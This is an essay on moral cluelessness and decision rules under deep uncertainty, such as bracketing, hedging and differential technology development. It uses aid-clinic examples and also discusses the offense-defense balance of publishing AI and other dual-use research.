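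Chappell and Mogensen have both suggested that if an argument implies that no action is better than any other, we may have more reason to reject one of its premises than to accept the conclusion. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see that an action has better total consequences, because that judgement can't be much more secure than our beliefs about what the consequences are. This reply is more convincing for a project meant to influence the next million years than for rescuing a child. But part of what seems obvious in the child's case may be that we ought to rescue her, which DiGiovanni doesn't deny.

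### Whether the unknown effects cancel

MacAskill and Soares have each given a simpler answer, which is that if we have no idea whether the effects we haven't thought of are good or bad, we should treat them as cancelling out in expectation and decide based on the effects we have thought of. Greaves treats the example of the old lady crossing the road similarly.

DiGiovanni objects in *Cluelessness* that not knowing the direction of undiscovered effects doesn't make the good and bad ones exactly balance. When we discover a new effect, we should also change our beliefs about those we haven't discovered, and this breaks the symmetry between good and bad effects.

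The symmetry can hold now even if a future discovery would break it. Before tossing an unfamiliar coin, I can think heads and tails equally likely, even though I know that a run of heads would change my mind. But anyone who thinks about these questions today has already made some discoveries. The campaigner who learned that her campaign might help a hostile AI now has some evidence about the effects she hasn't thought of.

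In the comments on DiGiovanni's summary, Robi Rahman replied that it would be good news if discoveries showed which way our estimates are biased, because we could then correct them and stop being clueless. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in several directions, and that it is unclear how much we should adjust overall. Finding one harmful side effect might suggest that there are more like it, but it might also mean that we have found the worst one, or that we have been looking harder for harms than for benefits.

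So the argument for cancellation works best when someone has no relevant evidence, which is rare. Rahman is right that some discoveries should change our estimates in a definite direction. If five aid projects in a row had provoked attacks, an agency planning a sixth should expect trouble rather than suspend judgement, even if it couldn't say exactly how much trouble to expect.

### Ordinary decisions

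Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, worries that the argument would prove too much. Even in fairly simple decisions, we use rough models and fail to think of some consequences. Since we aren't clueless about those decisions, it is unclear why we should be clueless about impartial good.

DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree, with a threshold past which two actions become incomparable. They cross it when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details of a coarse model. According to his *Cluelessness*, a deep understanding of how an action leads to its results and a record of consistent success in similar situations can keep actions comparable. Someone trying to improve the whole future of the universe lacks both, unlike a doctor treating a broken arm.

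The difficulty of saying exactly where the threshold lies isn't a good objection to it, since most useful distinctions have unclear boundaries. The important question is whether every decision about impartial good falls beyond it. Pressing a button that was certain to leave every being in the universe better off forever would be better than not pressing it. DiGiovanni has to show that no action available to us is similar enough to pressing that button.

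An agency working near al-Shabaab is somewhere between the doctor and the altruist with cosmic ambitions. It understands how food prevents starvation, and agencies have delivered food in Somalia for decades. It knows less about how tolls affect the fighting, and almost nothing about how either will affect the world in 500 years. If its goal is to keep people in one region alive over the next few years, the possibility of effects nobody has thought of gives it a good reason to consult people who know the armed group, start small and watch for surprises, but not much reason to suspend judgement about that goal. It would still need a further argument to justify ignoring the more distant effects.

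### Starting with reasons

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, published critiques of DiGiovanni's argument from a competition it had organised. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition received 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, whose ideas DiGiovanni had drawn on. They awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. Because DiGiovanni was a judge, their decision isn't strong evidence that his argument is sound, though the judges did explain what they found unconvincing.

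James Aitchison's entry, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, challenges the normative premise. He asks whether the idealised self has only our evidence and unlimited power to reason, or knows every fact about the future, since these are different standards. He also doubts that even complete knowledge would produce a single ranking, because there may be no common scale for human happiness, the pain of fish and the experiences of insects.

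DiGiovanni's summary responds to the first point with Clifton's idea of a reasoner who has the same evidence as we do but can consider vastly more hypotheses in much more detail. The second point may be true, but it doesn't help Aitchison much, because if no common scale exists, even more actions are incomparable than DiGiovanni claims.

Aitchison proposes starting with the reasons we can identify. In his example, someone considers giving £1,000 to an anti-malaria charity. The cost to the donor is a modest reason against giving, and the chance of saving a child is a strong reason in favour. The child may grow up to eat many animals that suffer, which could be a very large reason against, but nobody knows how large. Aitchison argues that the mere possibility of unidentified effects doesn't create a reason equal and opposite to a benefit we have evidence for.

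That is true, but DiGiovanni relies on more than a bare possibility. He argues that there are weighty considerations on both sides and that their balance is unclear. Aitchison admits that the donor may remain clueless about whether donating is better overall. He explains why the child's life counts in favour of donating, which DiGiovanni can accept, but the donor also needs to know whether it outweighs the considerations against donating.

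### Tossing a coin between two clinics

Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't follow even if we use a set of probability distributions. According to Aldred and Tremlett's account of the judges' comments, Thornley begins with actions that aren't best on any distribution in the set. Under standard assumptions, for each such action, some random choice between other actions is better on every distribution.

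The clinic can illustrate this. With an expected harm rate of $k$, the full-size clinic is worth $100 - 10k$ healthy years and the smaller one $45 - 5k$. As before, the smaller one is never the best option if the charity can also do nothing. Now suppose the charity tosses a fair coin, running the full-size clinic on heads and no clinic on tails. This has an expected value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 10k) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 50 - 5k,$$

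which is five healthy years better than the smaller clinic whatever $k$ is. So the charity can justifiably prefer the coin toss to the smaller clinic, and at least one comparison survives.

Thornley uses this to suggest a partial rule that we should exclude the actions we can identify as never best and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one distribution. Clifton found the argument neat but thought that being uniquely best on one distribution was very weak support, since the same action could be terrible on another. For example, working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution, and leaving to campaign for a pause in development might be best on another. He also doubted that we can tell in practice which actions are never best, and that people who use sets of probabilities have to prefer randomising.

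The clinic example supports the first of these doubts. The coin toss is better than the smaller clinic on every distribution only because the smaller clinic's effects are so simple. If a rival militia would attack a large clinic but might overlook a small one, the smaller clinic could be better on some distributions. DiGiovanni's empirical premise implies that real actions always have complications like this. Thornley has shown that the conclusion doesn't follow from imprecise probabilities alone, so DiGiovanni needs the empirical premise to hold even for very similar actions.

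### Comparisons that come in degrees

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, Magnus Vinding criticizes the rule that one action is better than another only if it is better under every probability distribution. Like Lewis, he objects that one distribution under which the other action is better is enough to make the two incomparable. He suggests that one action can be better than another to a greater or lesser degree.

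One of Vinding's formulas subtracts the midpoint of one action's range of expected values from the midpoint of the other's, then divides by half the sum of the two ranges' widths. If the clinic's harm rate lies between 2 and 9.9, its expected value runs from +1 to +80, and its score against doing nothing is $40.5 / 39.5 \approx 1.03$. If the highest harm rate is 10.1 instead, the expected value runs from −1 to +80 and the score is $39.5 / 40.5 \approx 0.98$. Under maximality, this tiny increase in the highest harm rate means the manager no longer has to run the clinic. Vinding's score hardly changes, which seems more sensible.

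Clifton pointed out that adding the same background events to both actions can reverse the result, which is a serious drawback. Vinding himself gives an example with two actions, $A$ and $B$, and four probability functions. The background, $Z$, is worth −1 on the first two functions and +1 on the other two.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
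| $A$ | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| $A$ with $Z$ | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $B$ with $Z$ | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

$A$ has the higher midpoint until we include $Z$, and then $B$ does. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because our expectations about the total outcome include the background. But then a charity's choice between two clinics in Somalia could depend on its uncertainty about a war on another continent that neither clinic affects. Greaves's point that whatever happens either way cancels out seems much more plausible. Vinding offers the formula only as a simple example, and another way of measuring degrees might avoid the problem.

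DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the criticism of maximality, but he worries that a graded rule only moves the difficulty, because we don't know whether the best plausible result of an action is further from zero than the worst. For the clinic, the midpoint between the best and worst plausible results is +5 if the highest plausible harm rate is 17, but −5 if it is 19. The manager would need to know that rate quite accurately, and it is the figure she is least likely to know.

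Vinding replies that far fewer actions would be incomparable under a graded rule. He also finds that the arguments for some strategies, such as saving money and doing research until we understand more, seem stronger than the arguments against them. He suggests comparing the best-supported strategy with the one that looks worst, since the gap between them may be large enough to be clear even with vague estimates. DiGiovanni objects that even saving and research could have large unintended effects on which future gets locked in. Vinding answers that such effects should weaken our confidence in a comparison, but that we would need a further argument to show that they leave us with no confidence at all.

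## Leaving out the effects one cannot judge

People who can't tell whether an action's distant effects are good or bad usually ignore them and decide based on the effects they can judge. An aid agency working near al-Shabaab does this if it feeds a district without asking how the food might change the world in 500 years. The justification for this habit isn't obvious, since the ignored effects may be far larger than the others and may not cancel out.

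In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and a colleague (2025) try to turn this idea into a precise rule, which they call bracketing. They offer it as a different account of what someone who cares about consequences should do when she can't rank actions by their total consequences, not as a quick way to estimate which total is best.

### Two versions of the rule

Like Mogensen, Kollin and colleagues represent uncertainty with a set of probability functions. They also divide an action's consequences by beneficiary. One action is clearly better than another for a beneficiary, or for a group, if its expected value for them is at least as high on every function in the set and higher on at least one. If each action has the higher expected value on some function, we are clueless about which is better for them.

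Bottom-up bracketing considers beneficiaries one at a time. It sets aside everyone we are clueless about, adds up the effects on the rest, and recommends an action if it is clearly better for them as a group.

Top-down bracketing considers every group for which we can judge the effects, unless it is part of a larger group for which we can also judge them. If one action is at least as good for all of these groups and clearly better for at least one, top-down bracketing recommends that action. If one action is better for some of the groups and another is better for others, it gives no verdict.

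The paper's main example is Mogensen's choice between bednets and wishes. Protecting a child from malaria is worth 10 units and granting a sick child's wish is worth 1. Future people get −100 if the world's resources run out and 50 if they don't, so with a probability $q$ of depletion their expected value is

$$-100q + 50(1-q) = 50 - 150q.$$

Suppose $q$ is 30% if the donor pays for a wish, but could be anything from 20% to 80% if she pays for bednets, because saving lives affects the size of the population.

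| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child hoping for a wish | Future people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 20 | −60 to 30 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The total for bednets could be higher or lower than 6, so the donor can't rank the totals. But she is clueless only about the effects on future people. Both versions leave those effects out and recommend bednets, by 10 units to 1.

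The paper uses a range of 30% to 80%, which doesn't give this result. At 30%, future people get 5 whichever charity receives the money, and at any higher figure the bednets leave them worse off. By the paper's definition, bednets are then clearly worse for future people, although the text describes the comparison as indeterminate. The bottom-up version therefore sets nobody aside, and the total for bednets, −60 to 15, can't be ranked against the wish's total of 6. In the top-down version, the two children together do better with bednets, but the sick child and future people together do better with the wish. So neither version ranks one charity above the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists only one version of the paper by Kollin and colleagues, dated 8 September 2025, so the slip seems to be uncorrected.

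It is easy to repair, but it shows how much can depend on the endpoint of a range. If the lowest probability is 29.5%, the bottom-up version recommends bednets and the top-down version still gives no verdict. If it is 29%, both versions recommend bednets. No donor could know the probability of resource depletion that accurately.

### When the bottom-up version picks the worse total

Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because the other version can recommend an action whose total value is certain to be lower than an alternative's. Their example is abstract, but an agency could face a similar case. Suppose fighting will reach one of two villages, and the agency has no idea which, so its set includes every probability from 0 to 1. Plan A helps whichever village the fighting reaches, and also helps a patient in town. Plan B helps the village that the fighting spares, where aid does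 twice as much good.

| Plan and outcome | Patient | North village | South village | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fighting in the north | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, fighting in the south | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, fighting in the north | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, fighting in the south | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The agency is clueless about which plan is better for the north village, and likewise for the south. The bottom-up version sets both villages aside and recommends plan A because of the patient's single unit, even though plan B does more good in total wherever the fighting goes. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that one should choose an option whose total is better in every possible circumstance. The top-down version recommends plan B, because the agency can judge the three beneficiaries together. It never contradicts a clear comparison of totals.

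Someone who thinks that reasons to help come from individuals could still defend plan A, because the patient has a definite complaint against plan B and neither village has one against plan A. But if the villages could agree in advance to share whatever they received, both would want plan B, which would give them 10 units each instead of 5. That seems a good reason to consider the villages together.

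The bottom-up version could also be amended to follow the totals when they are clear and set people aside only when they aren't. Kollin and colleagues point out that the same problem then arises in a different case. If there is also a distant population about whom the agency is clueless, large enough to make the overall total unclear, the amended rule leads back to plan A, even though nothing has changed for the patient or the villages.

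The top-down version also has an odd implication. Suppose a second patient also gains one unit from plan A. An agency responsible for the first patient and the north village will set the village aside and prefer plan A. Another agency, responsible for the second patient and the south village, will do the same. If the agencies merge, they will prefer plan B, by 20 units to 12. Kollin and colleagues accept this, because the villages together provide a strong reason that neither provides alone. In practice, a charity with a narrow remit can apply the rule correctly and still choose an option that a coordinating body would clearly reject.

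### Whether bracketing helps the clinic

The manager of the clinic that pays fees to an armed group can't tell whether the clinic does more good than harm overall, but she can tell who gains and who loses. If the group would have raised half the money anyway, the patients gain 100 healthy years and the group's victims lose between 20 and 400. The size of the victims' loss is unclear, but they are worse off on every probability function, so bracketing doesn't leave them out.

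The bottom-up version therefore sets nobody aside. Adding everything up gives a total between −300 and +80, so this version can't rank running the clinic against closing it. Under the top-down version, the effects on the patients favour running it and the effects on the victims favour closing it, so there is no verdict either. Kollin and colleagues get the same result in an abstract case with the same structure.

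Dividing the two groups into individuals doesn't help. Suppose 100 patients each gain a year and 20 victims share the harm equally. Running the clinic is clearly better for a group made up of all the patients and any five victims, and clearly worse for a group made up of all the victims and any 20 patients. Adding anyone else to either group makes the comparison unclear, so the top-down version still yields groups with conflicting results.

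So a helper who uses bracketing can't ignore the people a harmful actor will hurt just because the amount of harm is uncertain. The manager still has to compare the harm rate with the break-even rate. If the armed group would have raised 95% of the money anyway, the total is positive throughout the range, and the manager should run the clinic under both versions.

Under both versions, the manager should also run the clinic in a different case, where it pays no fee but may affect the fighting. It might draw fighters into the area, or both sides might agree to keep away from it. Suppose its expected effect on nearby villagers is between a loss of 300 healthy years and a gain of 200. Adding the patients' gain of 100 gives a total between −200 and +300. Since the manager is clueless about the effect on the villagers, under both versions she sets it aside and decides based on the patients alone.

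This result would be the same if the possible loss were three million years, or even if the villagers might lose 300 years but could gain at most one. That range is almost entirely bad, but the effect's sign still counts as unclear, so bracketing removes it. If the largest possible gain fell from one year to zero, the villagers would count again and the recommendation would disappear. Gregory Lewis's complaint that maximality gives a single probability function too much power applies here too. A manager could get the answer she wants by thinking of one far-fetched way in which her clinic might benefit the people it endangers.

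### How to divide the effects

The verdict can also depend on whether a group counts as one beneficiary or several. Suppose the villagers in the last example live in two villages. Because of the clinic, the eastern village loses between 50 and 350 years and the western village gains between 50 and 250. If the two effects vary independently, the combined range is still −300 to +200, but the manager is no longer clueless about either village. In the bottom-up version, the manager sets nobody aside and can't rank the totals. In the top-down version, the effects on the patients and the western village favour the clinic, while the effect on the eastern village counts against it. Considering the villages separately is therefore enough to remove the recommendation to run the clinic.

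Treating each person as a separate beneficiary can exclude effects that we can judge well, even though it seems natural because people are what the helper cares about. Imagine a project that gives someone a small benefit today and leaves toxic waste that will almost certainly injure a woman in a hundred years. The project also slightly raises or lowers the chance of a long dictatorship, and nobody can tell which. If the dictatorship would matter more to her than the injury, we are clueless about whether the project makes her life better or worse. Both versions then exclude all effects on her, including the injury, and recommend the project because of the small benefit.

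AI safety research can lead to the same difficulty. The people who benefit from a safer product would also suffer in a catastrophe. If nobody can tell whether publishing a safety technique makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and that risk matters more to each user than the safer product does, then we are clueless about whether publishing makes any user better or worse off overall. If we set aside everyone about whom we are clueless, there is nobody left for whose sake we could publish.

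Kollin and colleagues suggest that the beneficiaries should perhaps be short episodes in people's lives. Then the woman's injury and the next few months of using a safer product would both count. But this doesn't solve a problem with future people, which arises because our actions affect who is born. In *Bracketing cluelessness*, an informal companion to the paper, Clifton (2025) notes that we could put all the happy people who would exist only if we act in one group, and those who would exist only if we don't in another. If never existing counts as zero, the first group is better off if we act and the second if we don't. We could then rarely use the top-down version to judge anything with lasting effects.

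Clifton thinks regions of space and time would work better than people as beneficiaries. A place in the far future might contain a happy person whether or not we act, and we have no idea whether acting makes that more likely. We can then set the region aside without asking who lives there. But he worries that regions don't seem to matter morally, whereas the people in them do. The same choice arises in infinite ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with infinitely many people. There too, rules based on regions rank more options than rules based on people.

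Using regions wouldn't help with the two villages, because they are different places. It also wouldn't settle one of Clifton's other examples, a campaign to reduce meat-eating. The campaign spares farmed animals a great deal of suffering, but it may also leave more land for wild animals, whose lives may be bad. If we can judge the effect on each group but not on both together, the effect on farmed animals counts for the campaign and the effect on wild animals counts against it. Clifton uses the example to show that bracketing can leave altruists with no more guidance than they had before, though he doesn't claim that this is the right analysis of a real campaign. He also warns that altruists still have to investigate the knock-on effects of near-term projects.

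### Rankings that go in circles

Both versions can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues give an example, adapted here to three relief plans. An aid agency knows how each plan would affect its patients, but the effect on villagers depends on whether a truce holds, and the agency has no idea how likely that is.

| Plan | Patients | Villagers if the truce holds | Villagers if it fails |
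|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The villagers do better with B than with A if the truce holds, and worse if it fails. The agency therefore leaves out the effects on the villagers and ranks A above B, because A is better for the patients. It leaves out the villagers again when it compares B with C, and ranks B above C because B is better for the patients. But C is better for the villagers than A by 8 or 10 units, whether or not the truce holds. This outweighs the patients' loss of 2, so the agency ranks C above A. The rankings form a circle because the agency leaves out the villagers in two comparisons and counts them in the third.

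Many philosophers think the meaning of "better than" rules out circular rankings. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can be a rule for which of two available plans the agency should choose, without implying that the chosen plan is better.

That still leaves the agency with three plans, each ranked below one of the others. Kollin and colleagues suggest a rule that political scientists use for elections with circular results. The rule excludes an option if a second option beats it and also beats everything the first one beats. C beats A, for instance, but C doesn't beat B, which A beats, so the rule doesn't exclude A. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three plans are permissible. The rule does exclude a slightly worse copy of A, because A beats the copy and everything the copy beats.

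A more serious problem arises if the agency faces its choices one after another. Suppose it is running plan A and someone offers it A−, a version that is slightly worse for everyone. If it declines, it can switch to B, and if it declines that too, it can switch to C. An agency that works backwards will see that it would choose C over A at the last step. The step before is therefore a choice between B and C, and there it would choose B. This makes its first choice one between A− and B. Bracketing ranks A− above B, so the agency accepts A−, which is worse for everyone than A.

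To avoid this, Kollin and colleagues have the agency discard any complete plan of action that is clearly worse in total than another at some step, and then compare the rest. This rules out keeping A to the end and accepting A−, since C has a better total than either. The agency can still switch to B or hold out for C. The patients favour B, so the agency declines A− and switches to B.

This prevents the loss, but the agency gives up A for B even though bracketing ranks A above B. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they think clear comparisons of totals should take priority over bracketing. They are less confident about how their method handles research. New evidence might change whom the agency should set aside, and the method may not recommend gathering it even when that seems obviously right. This is a serious gap for aid agencies, which can often learn more about an armed group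 before committing.

### Whether it is impartial to set people aside

Bracketing doesn't treat anyone's welfare as less important because they live far away or haven't been born. In the clinic example, it set aside villagers down the road, but in practice it mostly leaves out future people, because we usually know least about how our actions affect them. Kollin and colleagues conclude that it favours projects with near-term benefits over those aimed at the far future. They argue that even if a distant outcome such as human extinction is clearly bad, we may still be clueless about which actions make it less likely.

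It is harder to explain why we should ignore a person when we can't tell which option is better for them. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that if two options are incomparable for one person, the reasons concerning that person aren't exactly balanced, so a small reason concerning someone else needn't settle the choice. Kollin and colleagues say this begs the question, because the bottom-up version of bracketing holds that such a person provides no reason either way. But their own case for bracketing is mostly that it matches common sense about examples like bednets. That gives people who don't share the intuition little reason to adopt the rule.

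DiGiovanni himself has doubted that a bracketing verdict is as urgent as one where the other effects cancel out, because he still cares about the effects he can't judge. One reply is that saving a child seems no less urgent if it is equally likely to lead to a great benefit or an equally great harm, but those effects cancel out in expectation. If the set of probability functions is wide, saving the child may be disastrous in expectation under many of them.

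### Bracketing moral views instead of people

If bracketing people gives no verdict, impartial consequentialism may leave almost everything permitted. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives the example of kicking a puppy. An onlooker who works on AI safety might be so outraged that she works harder, and her extra work might prevent a catastrophe or lead to one. If we can't weigh these possibilities, we can't say that kicking the puppy has worse total consequences than leaving it alone.

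Most people also give some weight to other moral views, on which the kick is wrong. But these views don't settle whether to kick if we combine views in a common way, by scoring each action on each view and averaging the scores according to how much weight each view deserves. If an action's score on one view covers a very wide range, its average score does too.

For example, suppose the clinic's manager gives 60% of her weight to impartial consequentialism, on which running the clinic scores between −300 and +80. She gives the other 40% to a view that she should keep her promises to her patients, on which it scores +20. The average runs from

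$$0.6 \times (-300) + 0.4 \times 20 = -172 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 20 = +56,$$

so she still can't decide. DiGiovanni proposes applying top-down bracketing to the views themselves. The manager sets consequentialism aside because she can't get a verdict from any combination that includes it. The promise-keeping view remains, and she runs the clinic.

The result may differ for someone with other moral views. If the manager splits the 40% equally between promise-keeping and a rule against paying armed groups, and running the clinic scores −50 on that rule, the two views together give $0.2 \times 20 + 0.2 \times (-50) = -6$. She should then close the clinic. Counting how many views permit each action would miss the difference between 20 and 50. When there are more than two actions, DiGiovanni first applies the exclusion rule for circular rankings. Where the scores allow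 it, he then chooses the remaining action that beats the others by the largest total margin.

Dividing up moral views can be as arbitrary as dividing up consequences. In an example that DiGiovanni credits to Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer finds a dangerous fault in a product and can either tell the press or report it internally. Either action is permissible if she sees herself as holding two broad views, but only one is permissible if she splits each view into two more specific ones, even though her overall opinions haven't changed. DiGiovanni leaves this problem to future work, though he argues that no sensible way of dividing the views would permit kicking the puppy.

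Another difficulty is that, on some views, the manager can judge effects in the far future. If she gives a little weight to the view that she should always act on her best guess, that view may assign the clinic an enormous score because of its effects over thousands of years, and so outweigh everything else. DiGiovanni replies that scores from different views aren't automatically on the same scale, and that he finds the reasons behind such best guesses too weak to justify an enormous score. This reply depends on his earlier arguments against best guesses, so someone who trusts best guesses more than he does could apply his rule and still base her decision on the far future.

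## Changing the action so that its sign is clearer

The clinic's manager could not reach a verdict by bracketing, because the armed group's victims lose something at every harm rate she considers plausible. She may do better to change the project than to look for another decision rule. The clinic's net value is $B - g(1-r)k$. She has little control over replacement, $r$, or the harm rate, $k$, but she can often reduce the group's gain, $g$, or pay for something that offsets the harm. She can also wait until she knows more.

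### Reducing the harmful actor's gain

If the group would have raised half the money anyway, the clinic provides 100 healthy years, adds $10,000 to the group's funds and breaks even at a harm rate of 10 healthy years lost per $1,000. Suppose the charity moves the clinic to a town where the group collects less. The clinic reaches fewer patients, so its benefit falls to 70 healthy years, but the group's extra gain falls from $10,000 to $2,000. The break-even harm rate rises to $70/2 = 35$. Over the plausible harm rates, from 2 to 40, the net value runs from +66 to −10 instead of from +80 to −300.

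Targeting raises the break-even rate whenever it cuts the gain by a larger proportion than the benefit, but a higher break-even rate doesn't guarantee a better project. If the harm rate is 2, the charity would produce a net 14 more healthy years by staying where it was. Moving is worthwhile only if the harm rate is above 3.75.

The charity could also set conditions, for example by announcing that it will leave if the fee exceeds a certain amount. This works only if the group believes the threat and wants the clinic to stay. Al-Shabaab expelled aid agencies during the 2011 famine, so it evidently doesn't always want them there. A group that accepts a cap on the fee may also make up the difference by taxing the clinic's staff, in which case $g$ hasn't fallen.

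### Offsetting the harm with a second action

Now suppose the charity leaves the clinic where it is and spends the equivalent of 15 healthy years on hiring local elders, who persuade the group to give most of the fee back to the town. The group's extra gain again falls from 10 to 2, and the net value becomes

$$100 - 15 - 2k,$$

which runs from +81 when $k$ is 2 to +5 when $k$ is 40. Running the clinic with the elders is better than doing nothing at every harm rate in the range. It is also better than running the clinic without them, though only by one healthy year at the lowest rate. Maximality used to permit both of those options, and it now forbids them.

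The margin is thin. If the group kept 2.2 instead of 2, the worst result would be −3.

In *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, Michael St Jules (2020) applies the same idea to whole portfolios of projects. He uses "deep uncertainty" to mean that we can't justify choosing one probability distribution over all the others. In his example, a project to improve human health might harm farmed animals, because people who live longer or get richer may eat more meat. A project for farmed animals might help or harm wild ones. He splits ten units of money among three projects, using invented ranges for their expected effects.

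| Project | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human health, 1 unit | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| Farmed animals, 4 units | −40 to 40 | 400 to 4,000 | −400 to 400 |
| Wild animals, 5 units | −50 to 50 | −50 to 50 | 500 to 5,000 |
| All three | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each project might be bad for somebody, but the portfolio is good for all three groups even if every effect is at the bottom of its range. St Jules concludes that doing nothing is no longer permissible. Among permissible portfolios, he prefers those that are better than doing nothing on every plausible view, but he describes this as more a personal preference than a requirement.

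A commenter called Nicolas pointed out that if we can add up the effects on the three groups, a combination of projects can beat doing nothing only if one of them already does so by itself. Here the wild-animal project does, since its worst total per unit of money is $100 - 10 - 10 = +80$. A donor who can calculate that doesn't need a hedge to rule out doing nothing.

St Jules accepts this for his example and gives two replies. We may be unable to add the effects up, because we don't know how to weigh a chicken's suffering against a person's. The effects may also depend on one another. Suppose projects A and B could each be worth anything from −1 to 2, but B is always worth 1 minus the value of A. Neither project on its own is sure to be better than doing nothing, but the two together are always worth 1.

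The clinic and the elders are an example of this second kind. The elders achieve nothing if there is no fee to give back, and they do the most good at the harm rates where the clinic does the most damage.

Many offsets, however, could be carried out without the project they offset. Suppose the charity could spend the same amount on helping merchants avoid a checkpoint, which would cost the group $8,000 whether or not the clinic opened. By itself, this project is worth $8k - 15$ healthy years, which is +1 if $k$ is 2 and +305 if $k$ is 40. With the clinic added, the total is +81 if $k$ is 2 and +5 if $k$ is 40. The pair is better than doing nothing, but at the highest harm rate it is 300 healthy years worse than the checkpoint project alone. So a helper can't defend a harmful project by pairing it with a good one that she could have carried out anyway.

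### Differential technology development

People who fund or regulate technology can choose which inventions to speed up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule for this, called differential technological development. Wen (2024), in *Differential technology development*, quotes a definition in which the aim is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

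Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in a paper also called *Differential technology development*, focus on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose a method for making dangerous viruses will become available in 10 years and a good defence in 12, and each year in between carries a 3% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is about 6%. A project that brings the defence forward by a year and the dangerous method by three months shortens the gap to 1.25 years and cuts the risk to about 4%. If it instead brings the method forward by a year and the defence by three months, the gap grows to 2.75 years and the risk rises to about 8%. The project speeds up both technologies in either case, but it lowers the risk only if it speeds up the defence more.

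In their summary of the preprint, the researchers distinguish three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from a dangerous one. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology. For example, a filter can stop an AI model from explaining how to make a virus. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people without changing the dangerous technology. Substitutes, such as solar power in place of coal, provide similar benefits with less risk.

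A safety technology can make a reckless developer's product easier to sell, and in some models of AI races it leads the developer to build something riskier. A defence such as a vaccine doesn't improve the product, and a good substitute takes customers away from it. So if two projects offer the same protection, the developer's gain from the safety technology is a reason to prefer a defence or a substitute.

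The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. Their main precedent is climate policy, where governments have advanced low-emission technologies ahead of dirtier ones. But the harm from coal was well known by then, and the effects of an AI technique that nobody has used yet are much harder to foresee. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, still claims only that both conditions sometimes hold.

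### Research that attackers and defenders can both use

Researchers who have made a discovery still have to decide whether to publish it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publication helps people who would misuse the research more than people who would guard against it.

An attacker gains little from a paper if he would have made the discovery himself, or if he lacks the skill or equipment to use it. The attackers who gain most can apply the research but couldn't have done it themselves. Defenders may also have known already, or be unable to use what they learn. But defenders also need an effective defence, which may not exist or may be expensive to distribute.

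These last two factors explain much of the difference between fields. When someone reports a flaw in a program, its maker can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Publishing how to enrich uranium would be even worse, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build defences such as bunkers.

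Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research is often less like the software case than AI researchers assume. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects AI output helps a little, but attackers can use it too. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They don't weigh the other benefits of open science, so this isn't a general argument for secrecy.

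Their framework mainly concerns deliberate misuse, but they suggest that it also applies to careless users, which would include reckless AI developers. When the risk is carelessness rather than deliberate misuse, researchers can sometimes fix the fault in the technology before they publish.

Shevlane and Dafoe would depart from the break-even calculation by excluding the argument that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. That argument amounts to claiming that replacement is close to 1. They would instead have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten teams each rely on the other nine to publish, all ten may publish something that none of them would have wanted released. This is a good reason for journals to adopt a common rule, but a less convincing reason for a team to hold back when it knows a rival's paper will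 appear next week, since its silence would delay attackers by only a week.

Since 2020, AI has weakened the framework's best example of research that favours defenders. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that they found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month, and that the hard part was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reported that programmers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed to open-source projects, and that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

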